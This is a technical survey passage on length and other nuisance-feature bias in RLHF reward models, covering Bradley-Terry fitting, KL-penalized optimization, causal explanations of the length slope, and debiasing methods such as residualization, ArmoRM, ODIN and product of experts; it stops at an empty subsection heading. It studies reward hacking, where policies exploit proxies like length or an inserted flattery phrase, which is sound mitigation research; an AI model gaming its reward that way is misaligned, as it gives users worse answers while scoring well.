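# Decorrelating reward signals from nuisance features and the reference distribution problem

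## Reward models, optimization and the length problem

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for how good the response is. Developers train it on comparisons made by people or other AI systems, then use its scores to improve a language model. Besides quality, the scores often reward length, formatting such as headings and bold text, or a confident tone, and a language model trained on them drifts toward those features.

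A common correction is to estimate how the score varies with the unwanted feature on a chosen set of responses, then subtract that part. This removes the correlation on those responses. But as the language model trains on the corrected score, it starts to write different responses, and the estimate may not hold for them. The reference distribution problem is how to choose the responses used to fit the correction and how far to trust it on others.

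Reward models are now one of several tools used in training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes many rounds of training with mixed methods. In mathematics or programming, an automatic check of the answer can replace the reward model's score, but most open-ended requests have no such check. The published recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 ends with a stage that combines automatic checks on reasoning problems with reward models for general use.

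### Learning a reward from comparisons

The training data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a label for the better one. The usual recipe takes a language model, adds a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, and fits the result to the labels with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a judge prefers the first of two responses is then

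$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a reward model scores one answer 2.0 and another 1.0. The predicted probability that the judge prefers the first is σ(1), or about 0.73. A gap of three points would give 0.95, and equal scores would give 0.5. Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the dataset. The loss on this pair is 0.31 if the judge chose the first answer and 1.31 if the judge chose the second, in which case the update narrows the gap.

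The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same predictions as scores of 2 and 1. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore can't detect an amount added to the reward that depends only on the prompt, even if that amount varies from prompt to prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two rewards that differ in this way equivalent. So a score of 5 on a tax question and a score of 3 on a request for a poem do not show that the tax answer is better.

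Prompt-specific constants in the reward can distort measurements of length bias. A pooled correlation between reward and length uses all responses to all prompts, while a within-prompt correlation compares only responses to the same prompt. If programming prompts have a high constant and also draw long answers, the pooled correlation will be positive even if the reward model never gives the longer of two answers to the same prompt a higher score.

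### Optimizing the reward

A language model under training is usually called a policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It draws N responses to a prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest reward.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead. It starts from a base policy, normally a model that already follows instructions, and looks for a new policy π that solves

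$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the new policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the base policy. The KL coefficient β weights the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimization. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the new policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the answers.

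The literature mostly uses two algorithms for this optimization. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits the size of each update and trains an additional network, the value model, to predict the reward, so that it can reinforce whatever earns more than predicted. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has no value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in the original experiments), then subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Any constant in the reward that depends only on the prompt therefore cancels, and only reward differences between answers to the same prompt affect training.

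The penalized objective has an exact solution, whatever the algorithm:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The formula multiplies the base policy's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Responses with high reward gain probability, and the others lose it. A one-point reward advantage multiplies the odds of one response against another by 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A response that the base policy would never produce still has zero probability. Real training moves the policy toward this distribution but only approximates it.

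Doubling every reward has the same effect on the solution as halving β. As *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out, a correction that changes the spread of the scores therefore also changes how hard the policy optimizes them, even if it leaves the ranking of every pair intact.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) turns the formula around. Solving it for the reward gives

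$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry comparison. The resulting loss is expressed in terms of the policy's own probabilities, and developers can minimize it directly on the comparison data, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The ratio of the two policies still defines an implicit reward. But there is no separate score to correct before training begins, so any adjustment for length has to be made in the loss or the data.

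### The length problem

All of these methods raise a score that is a proxy for answer quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the general failure, over-optimization, as a training reward that keeps rising while answer quality peaks and then declines. The best-documented form is over-optimization for length.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) supplied the early evidence. That evidence is now dated, since it comes from 7-billion-parameter Llama models and the public preference datasets of the time. The paper reports PPO runs on three tasks: long answers to general questions with human labels (WebGPT), technical questions with upvotes as labels (Stack), and assistant dialogue with synthetic preferences (RLCD). The labels favored longer answers only mildly. Always picking the longer answer agreed with them 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack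 and 63.1% on RLCD. The reward models favored length much more strongly. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. After PPO, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain from PPO came from longer answers. They sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards before and after PPO within each bucket. The gain within buckets, which a shift toward longer answers cannot explain, made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is based on little data, because the answers had grown so much that few buckets held many from both models. In a second WebGPT run with three times the KL coefficient,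 which kept the answers near their old length, the share was 15%. On Stack, the answers were already close to the length limit before training and had little room to grow. Even with these caveats, length accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

They then replaced the learned reward with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length, and ran PPO on that. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the base policy 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for PPO with the learned reward. A length bias in the judges could explain at most part of this result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the base policy gave even longer text on WebGPT and RLCD but won only 48% and 52% of the time.

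Developers have since curated their training data against verbosity, and current measurements of length bias are more mixed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. Four of the five are recent and score near the top of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. For each problem, they took a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of about the same length (171 words) and a padded rewrite of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with and without the padding.

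| Reward model | Correct answer ranked first, concise | Correct answer ranked first, padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model shows the classic bias toward longer answers. At ordinary length, it does no better than chance at ranking the correct answer first, but it succeeds about five times in six when that answer is padded. The four newer models err in the opposite direction by favoring shorter answers, which Fein and colleagues attribute to the curated data. Penalizing padding is defensible, but it becomes a problem when the penalty is large enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

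Even the sign of a single model's length bias depends on the data used to measure it. AllenAI-Llama-8B loses more accuracy to padding than any other model in the table, but its scores rise with length over the pooled prompts and responses of RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.37. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the ordinary correlation between its scores and length averages −0.06 on AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended instructions, and +0.03 on GSM8K.

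### One prompt, four responses

For example, suppose the prompt is "Why does bread dough rise?" and only four responses are possible. Response A only mentions yeast. B explains how yeast produces gas and how the dough traps it. C is B with a closing summary, and D adds a digression on the history of baking.

| Response | Length (words) | Reward | Probability under the base policy | Probability after optimization (β = 0.5) |
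|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 40% | 1% |
| B | 100 | 2 | 30% | 58% |
| C | 150 | 2 | 20% | 38% |
| D | 200 | 1 | 10% | 3% |

The nuisance feature here is length, a measurable property of a response that should not itself earn reward. Many other nuisance features are as easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, and the double asterisks that produce bold text.

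The reference data are the prompts and responses used to fit the correction. If they are a thousand draws from the base policy, about 400 will be copies of A and 100 copies of D, and the reference distribution is the fourth column of the table. A policy-induced distribution is the distribution of responses that a trained policy or a selection rule produces. The last column is one example, calculated from the formula for the ideal solution. Best-of-4 sampling would induce a different one, in which B or C is selected 94% of the time.

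On the reference data, reward and length have a correlation of 0.64, and the fitted line rises by 0.6 points for every 50 words. On the optimized policy's responses, the correlation is −0.01, even though no score has changed and the average length has risen from 100 to 121 words. The original correlation came from A, which is short because it is incomplete, and optimization has almost eliminated A. Subtracting 0.6 points per 50 words now would put C below B, although the reward model scored them equally.

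Lamparth and colleagues state that the linear dependence of a reward on a feature is determined jointly by the reward, the set of features and the distribution, so it changes with the distribution. Optimization changes the distribution by design, so any correction fitted on the reference data may no longer hold on the responses the trained policy produces.

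## Deciding how much of the length effect is bias

A fitted line shows how much the reward rises with length, but not why, because different causes can produce the same slope. In the bread example, the reward rose because the shortest answer was incomplete. A developer therefore has to decide which part of the relationship is bias before correcting for it.

### Three explanations for one slope

The prompt may affect both length and reward, which would make it a confounder. Hard prompts, for example, may draw long answers and also get high scores. Subtracting the pooled slope would then penalize the longer of two equally good answers to the same prompt.

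The remedy is to compare answers within each prompt. Lamparth and colleagues define a version of the regression that first subtracts each prompt's average reward and average length. If the slope is large in the pooled data but small after this step, the pooled slope comes from differences between prompts. Other confounders can remain. For example, if the responses come from several language models, the stronger models may write answers that are both longer and more accurate.

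*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case that adjustment handles well. A hidden variable raises both content quality and length, while preference depends on content alone. An ordinary fitted reward gives length a positive weight, so padding a response raises its reward. Using length to predict both the preference and an estimate of content, then subtracting those predictions, brings the weight on length close to its true value of zero. But this adjustment requires an estimate of content, which a developer who regresses reward on length alone does not have.

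Longer answers may also score higher because they contain more information, which raters value. Information is then a mediator, a step on the causal path from length to reward. Raters or the reward model itself may also favor length even when the extra words add nothing, and only this effect is clearly bias.

| Why longer answers score higher | Effect of padding an answer | Effect of subtracting the slope |
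|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts get long answers and high scores | None | Adds an unjustified penalty if the data are pooled |
| Longer answers contain more information | None | Removes reward for information |
| Raters or the reward model favor length itself | Raises the score | Removes the bias |

In practice the explanations overlap. Lamparth and colleagues describe length as a typical mixed case, because longer answers can be more comprehensive but are also tied to hedging and flattery.

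### Total effects, direct effects and over-adjustment

The total effect of length is the change in reward when an answer gets longer and everything that depends on length changes with it. The direct effect is the change in reward when length varies and the information stays the same.

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for each relevant fact and 0.2 points for every 50 words, regardless of content. Suppose also that answers in the reference data contain, on average, one relevant fact per 50 words. Regressing reward on length then gives the total effect, 1.2 points per 50 words, although the direct effect is only 0.2.

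| Answer | Facts | Words | Original reward | After subtracting the total effect | After subtracting the direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1 | 50 | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Brief, then padded | 1 | 200 | 1.8 | −3 | 1 |
| Thorough | 4 | 200 | 4.8 | 0 | 4 |
| Thorough, a little wordy | 4 | 250 | 5.0 | −1 | 4 |

Subtracting the total effect leaves the brief and the thorough answer tied, and puts the slightly wordy one below both. This is over-adjustment, because the correction has removed part of the reward that tracked real quality. A regression on both length and the number of facts would recover the direct effect, but it requires a measure of the facts and data in which answers with the same facts differ in length. Lamparth and colleagues argue more generally that a regression slope is not a direct effect, and that identifying a direct effect takes either experiments or independence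 assumptions that preference data don't justify.

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, by Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, calls a variable a "bad control" if including it in a regression moves the estimate away from the effect of interest. Examples are a mediator, when the goal is to estimate the total effect, and a common consequence of two variables. If correctness and length both help an answer win comparisons, short winning answers will tend to be correct, since they won without the help of length. A correction fitted only on winning answers would therefore tend to underestimate the length bias.

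The phrase "direct effect" can also mislead, because its meaning depends on which cause is being studied. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusts a benchmark's win rates for length and describes the adjusted rate as an estimate of a direct effect. The cause there is the choice of language model, and the adjustment removes the part of a model's advantage that comes through length, including the value of any information that needed more words.

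### Evidence on information and bias

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two. They split answer quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and they treat it as independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the text, which they measure by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. GPT-4 was both the judge and the standard opponent on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, so its own unmodified answers count as winning 50% of the time.

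Repeating each GPT-4 answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%. The win rate also fell when GPT-4 was asked for verbose answers full of unrelated detail, with information mass kept about the same. When prompts asked for concise or detailed answers, detailed answers did best and concise ones worst, matching the order of their information mass. A prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate to 70.2%. Across six sets of instructions, the average gain from this prompt ranged from 16.5 percentage points for GPT-4 to 23.4 for GPT-3.5.

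Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects win rates mainly through information. Their results show that extra words alone are not enough to win. But repeating an answer three times is an obvious defect, and the judge could penalize it while still favoring subtler padding. Asking for detail changes length and information together, so it can't separate their effects. In one of their examples, a question about whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 preferred the long answer while human raters preferred the concise one, which suggests that some bias remains.

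The value of extra words also depends on the prompt. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) contrast requests for a simple but full explanation with narrow factual questions, such as what makes garlic taste spicy. They trained reward models on WebGPT comparisons in four ways: standard training, training on length-balanced data, ODIN, and their own method. ODIN separates a length score from a quality score and discards the length score. Their method also separates the two scores, but a third component uses the prompt to set how much of the length score to add back.

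| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors where raters chose the longer answer | Errors where raters chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Prompt-dependent | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Bu and colleagues call the comparisons in the third column length-sensitive and those in the fourth length-neutral, and they attribute the higher error rates in the third to uniform debiasing. But the split depends on whether the rater chose the longer answer, not on the prompt. A rule that always picks the longer answer would get every length-sensitive comparison right and every length-neutral one wrong. Any method that relies less on length will therefore tend to lose accuracy on the length-sensitive comparisons, even if their prompts did not need long answers.

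The drop in overall accuracy is better evidence of over-adjustment, but it is still ambiguous. If the raters favored padding, a reward model without that bias would agree with them less often. Bu and colleagues also compared four forum topics: academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. The correlation between human ratings and length differed by topic, and the prompt-dependent model followed those differences more closely than the standard model or ODIN. This supports the claim that one slope cannot fit every prompt, but it does not show whether people valued the information or the length.

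The right amount of correction also varies between reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* tested a fixed penalty per character on RewardBench. For FsfairX, a reward model with a strong preference for long answers, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.5% where the better answer was longer but rose from 77.9% to 85.1% where it was shorter, and overall accuracy rose by three points. For GRM, which was already about equally accurate in both cases, the same penalty lowered accuracy by 1.8 points in one case and raised it by 1.7 in the other, and overall accuracy barely changed.

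The paper's own method aims to measure a controlled direct effect, the difference between two rewards when a mediator is held at a fixed value. The mediators are neurons whose activity tracks length or other surface features, and the method sets each one to its median activity. This avoided the loss of accuracy on longer answers, but for FsfairX it left accuracy on shorter answers almost unchanged, at 78.0%.

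### Counterfactual invariance

Another approach starts from how an unbiased reward should behave. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, formalized a common test of language classifiers: change something irrelevant, such as the gender of a sentence's subject, and see whether the prediction changes. Let T(z) be the prompt and response as they would have been if the nuisance feature had the value z. A reward r is counterfactually invariant to the feature if

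$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z \text{ and } z'.$$

For length, this means that a 50-word version and a 200-word version of the same answer get the same score.

Ordinary preference data never contain both versions. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what an invariant predictor must look like in the data that do exist, which depends on how those data arose:

- Sometimes the label shapes the text, as when a reviewer settles on a star rating and then writes the review. Among examples with the same label, the prediction must then be independent of the nuisance feature.
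- More often in reward modeling, the text shapes the label, because a rater reads an answer and then judges it. If nobody selected the examples in a way that links label and feature, the prediction must be independent of the feature across all examples.
- If such selection did take place, the condition is again independence among examples with the same label. This case requires that the feature and the label have no common cause, and that the feature's link to the label is purely spurious.

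Enforcing the wrong condition can damage a good reward model. Suppose someone filters a dataset so that most of the correct answers are long. A perfect reward model gives correct answers high scores, so its scores will rise with length over the whole dataset, and removing that correlation would make the model less accurate.

Fawkes and Evans (2023) show more generally, in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, that an invariant score is independent of the feature after conditioning on any valid adjustment set, a set of variables that blocks every non-causal path between feature and score without blocking the causal ones. When hard prompts lead to both longer and better answers, the prompt belongs in that set. An invariant score is then independent of length within each prompt, but not necessarily in the pooled data.

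They also prove that the reverse does not hold. No set of independence conditions limits how often a score would change if the feature changed. For example, suppose that half of all short answers and half of all long answers get a high score. Every answer might keep its score at any length. Or half the answers might score high only when long and the other half only when short, so that changing the length always changes the score. Both possibilities produce the same data.

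Something similar happens with real reward models. In tests by Fein and colleagues, AllenAI-Llama-8B lost much of its accuracy when answers were padded, although its scores had almost no correlation with length among answers to the same problem.

Requiring the reward to be invariant to length can be too strict. Changing an answer's length also changes everything that length affects. If shortening an answer removes information, an invariant reward cannot depend on that information. Fawkes and Evans prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that the nuisance feature does not affect. If length affects every property of a response, an invariant reward must give every response the same score. Defining the nuisance feature as padding instead of word count would avoid this problem, but padding is much harder to measure.

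### Reward models built on these conditions

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, turned the independence condition into a training penalty. They sort responses into bins by length and compare the distributions of rewards in each pair of bins with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big),$$

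where P_m(r) is the distribution of rewards in bin m and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An unconditional version compares all responses together. A conditional version compares chosen responses with chosen ones and rejected with rejected.

Their flattery test shows why the choice between the conditional and unconditional penalties matters. They added "Yes, you are right" to the chosen answer in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%, then trained policies on the resulting reward models. With a standard reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase on 93% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 63% and the conditional penalty to 20%. This fits the theory, because the experiment tied the phrase to the label. But in a sentiment task built from film reviews, where the training data also tied a topic to the label, the conditional penalty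 cut accuracy on reviews that mentioned music from 74% to 56%, while the unconditional penalty raised it to 88%.

For length, Wang and colleagues report that their method gets better win rates than a standard reward model with a length penalty. They also found that stronger regularization made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. This is evidence that the model is less biased toward long answers, but not that it is invariant to length, because an invariant model's rankings would show no trend with length. The method also doesn't determine whether length is a bias. Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that "true" causes are those the user believes to be true, so the developer decides this by choosing which feature to penalize.

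Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming the feature in advance. Their model, CausalRM, splits the internal representation of a prompt and response into a causal and a non-causal part, and calculates the reward from the causal part only. A separate network is trained to predict preferences from the non-causal part, while the representation is trained to make that prediction fail. Another loss term requires the two parts together to preserve the original information.

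Yang and colleagues report that the reward becomes less sensitive to length and flattery. But the training objective separates information by whether it predicts the labels. If raters favor length for its own sake, length helps predict their choices, so the objective tends to keep it in the causal part. A separate penalty on the amount of information in that part may remove some of the length information, but the labels alone are not enough to determine that length is a bias.

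### Can length change on its own?

All of this assumes that length can vary while content stays the same. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to produce a 50-word version of a 100-word response. Some combinations of length and other features are impossible. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks, so the number of exclamation marks cannot vary independently of length.

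Some combinations that are possible may still be missing from the data. Statisticians use the term "positivity" for the requirement that they be present. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) applies this requirement to AlpacaEval, where estimating the effect of length requires some long and some short answers from every model. AlpacaEval does not check for these, and the paper suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers when they are missing.

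Editing answers can supply the missing comparisons. In the example with facts, adding words but no facts would change the reward by 0.2 points per 50 words. This is the direct effect, and the regression estimate was 1.2. But an editor, human or machine, usually changes other things besides length.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by rewriting each response twice. To measure how length affects a long answer's reward, it has a language model shorten the answer and then lengthen the result. It compares the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that side effects common to both cancel.

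They tested the idea on film reviews by measuring how starting with a vowel, which should not matter, affected the score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also fixed the typos and raised the score to −5.6, so the vowel appeared to lower the score by two points. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave the correct effect of zero.

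On several leading reward models of the time, the double rewrite gave much smaller length effects than a simple comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of the simple comparison.

Their proof that the method works assumes that side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward adds to the feature's effect. The first assumption is doubtful for length, since lengthening an answer tends to add facts and shortening it tends to remove them. That would normally make the estimated effect too large, so their small estimates are still evidence against a strong direct bias in those models. The padding results of Fein and colleagues show that other reward models react strongly to length, in either direction.

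An estimate from edited pairs is also an average over the responses that were edited. Reber and colleagues distinguish the feature's effect on responses that have it from its effect on those that lack it, and find that the two can differ substantially. Shortening long answers and lengthening short ones may therefore give different corrections, and a correction measured on a base policy's short answers may be wrong for the longer answers the policy writes after training.

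## Fitting the feature's contribution and subtracting it

Once a developer has decided that part of the reward is bias, they estimate that part for each response. The simplest method fits a straight line to the reference data. Other methods fit a curve, build the correction into the reward model's training, or edit the model's internal activations. The methods differ in what they set to zero, and therefore in what they assume about true quality.

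### Subtracting a straight line

Linear residualization regresses the reward on the nuisance feature and keeps only what the regression leaves unexplained. For a response with reward r and length z, the corrected reward is

$$r_{\text{corr}} = r - b\,(z - \bar z), \qquad b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)},$$

where z̄ is the average length in the reference data and b is the slope of the least-squares line. Including z̄ keeps the average reward the same and has no effect on comparisons.

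Suppose the reference data are five responses to one prompt, with an average length of 300 words and an average reward of 3.

| Response | Length | Reward | Length minus average | Reward minus average | Product | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | −200 | −2 | 400 | 2.6 |
| B | 200 | 3 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| C | 300 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| D | 400 | 5 | 100 | 2 | 200 | 4.2 |
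| E | 500 | 4 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.4 |

The products add up to 800 and the squared length differences to 100,000, so the slope is 0.008 points per word, or 0.8 points per 100 words. Response E is 200 words longer than average and loses 1.6 points, which moves it from second place to fourth. Response A gains 1.6 points and moves from last place to third. The corrected rewards have zero linear correlation with length.

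Decorrelated rewards can still depend on length. If the five rewards had been 1, 3, 4, 3 and 1, the slope would have been zero and the correction would have changed nothing, even though length would have determined the reward exactly. Independence is a stronger condition than decorrelation, because it requires that knowing the length gives no information about the reward.

The method assumes that true quality has no linear correlation with length in the reference data. If longer answers there are better on average, the subtraction over-adjusts the reward.

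### Correcting for several features

A developer may want to remove several features at once, such as length and the number of headings. Correcting for them one at a time gives the wrong result if they are correlated. Suppose their correlation is 0.5 and the reward rises by 1 point for each standard deviation of either feature when the other is held fixed. A regression on length alone gives a slope of 1.5, because longer answers also tend to have more headings. After that contribution is subtracted, a regression on headings gives a slope of 0.75. After both subtractions, the reward falls by 0.375 points per standard deviation of length. A joint regression on both features gives the correct slope of 1 for each, and subtracting both contributions leaves a reward that is uncorrelated with either feature.

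The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, a standard result in econometrics, gives an equivalent way to compute the coefficient on length in a joint regression. Regressing length on all the other explanatory variables leaves residuals, the part of length that those variables do not predict. Regressing the reward on the same variables leaves the reward's residuals. The slope from regressing the reward residuals on the length residuals is exactly the coefficient on length in the joint regression.

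In the earlier example, a reward model gave 1 point per fact and 0.2 points per 50 words. Regressing length on the number of facts leaves the words beyond what those facts normally take, which are roughly the padding. The leftover reward rises by 0.2 points per 50 words of padding, which is the direct effect of length.

The theorem also implies that giving each prompt its own constant in a pooled regression produces the within-prompt slope. If a developer residualizes the reward on length and then regresses the residual on a quality measure that varies with length, the result will understate how closely the reward tracks quality. The quality measure needs the same adjustment for length.

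### A penalty on predicted verbosity

The reward model ArmoRM subtracts a verbosity score instead of a word count. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained it to predict 19 ratings of a response, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network sets the weight of each rating according to the prompt, and the weighted sum is the reward. Most of the ratings were highly correlated with verbosity, and the weights cannot be negative, so the sum would have inherited the bias. They therefore adjusted each rating:

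$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}.$$

ArmoRM sets each λ_i so that the adjusted rating has zero correlation with the verbosity rating on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated responses. With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, λ_i would be the regression slope from the formula above, with the verbosity rating in place of length. ArmoRM uses Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, so finding λ_i takes a numerical search. This relies on a similar assumption about quality, that properties such as helpfulness have no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback.

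Even on UltraFeedback, this does not guarantee that the final reward is uncorrelated with verbosity, because the condition applies to each rating separately and the gating weights change from prompt to prompt. It also does not guarantee zero correlation with actual length, because the verbosity rating is only the model's prediction.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model that supplied its backbone. A reward model with 340 billion parameters scored only slightly higher in 2024, at 89.3. But ArmoRM also differed from the ordinary model in its rating data and gating network, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of the verbosity penalty.

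### Subtracting a curve

A straight line fits poorly if rewards rise steeply among short answers and level off among long ones. Post-hoc reward calibration, a method by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, instead uses locally weighted regression, and it doesn't require retraining the reward model. To correct the score of a 300-word response, the procedure takes the reference responses closest to 300 words, gives the nearest ones the most weight and fits a line to their rewards as a function of length. It then subtracts the line's value at 300 words, which is the estimated contribution of length. Repeating the fit at other lengths produces a curve.

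This brings the average corrected reward to about zero at every length, which is stricter than requiring a zero slope. It also assumes more, because true reward must not depend on length.

Fein and colleagues tested the method on five reward models, using 64 responses to each prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts left out of the fit, the average size of the correlation between reward and length in the pooled data fell from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended. But the average within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

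On GSM8K, the within-prompt correlations of the four newer models were all within 0.03 of zero before calibration and between 0.07 and 0.15 after it. This is probably because harder problems get longer answers and lower scores, so the pooled curve falls with length, and subtracting it gives longer answers to the same problem an undeserved bonus. Calibrating within each prompt would avoid this, but it requires many scored responses per prompt.

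### Training length out of the reward model

Other methods change how the reward model learns. They use ordinary preference comparisons and add something that discourages the model from relying on length.

The oldest of them, *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), uses a second reward model to absorb the length bias, without measuring length. The main model had 7 billion parameters and the second had 560 million. The small model was given a higher learning rate and random noise in its input, so that it would learn mostly simple patterns such as length. The technique, called product of experts, multiplies the two models' preference probabilities and rescales the result, which amounts to adding their reward differences. If the small model already gives a long, preferred answer a two-point advantage, the combined probability that this answer is preferred is 88% before the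 main model contributes anything. The main model therefore gains little from learning the same pattern. After training, only the main model supplies rewards.

This procedure reduces the correlation between reward and length but does not force it, or any other quantity, to zero. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for a reward model based on BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 for one based on LLaMA, and from 0.18 to 0.15 for one based on Alpaca. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not eliminate length bias. It also assumes that whatever a small model can learn from noisy text is bias, so it could remove some easily recognized signs of quality.

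*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measures length explicitly. Its reward model has two output layers, or heads, on top of the same internal representation. One produces a quality score and the other a length score, and the preference loss uses their sum. Additional terms in the loss do the following:

- They push the correlation between the quality score and the number of tokens toward zero, and the correlation between the length score and the number of tokens toward one.
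- They make the weights of the two heads orthogonal, so that the heads read different directions of the representation.

A reward model could satisfy both conditions by setting the quality head's weights to zero, so Chen and colleagues fix the size of each head's weights. After training, they discard the length head. The method therefore treats any part of the raters' preferences that varies linearly with length as bias, even if it reflects extra information.

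The correlations in the loss are noisy because they are estimated within each training batch, separately for chosen and rejected responses. Even so, on the OpenAssistant test set, the Kendall correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. Chen and colleagues penalized only linear correlation, but the rank correlations nearly disappeared too.

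The results for individual pairs are more mixed. Where raters preferred the longer answer, accuracy fell from 86.8% with the standard model to 82.4% with ODIN, and where they preferred the shorter one, it rose from 39.3% to 45.4%. Since raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of the pairs, these figures imply that the standard model ranked the longer answer first about 78% of the time and ODIN about 73%. ODIN therefore still ranked the longer answer first more often than the raters did, even though its reward had almost no correlation with length over the whole test set.

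#### Curves and mutual information

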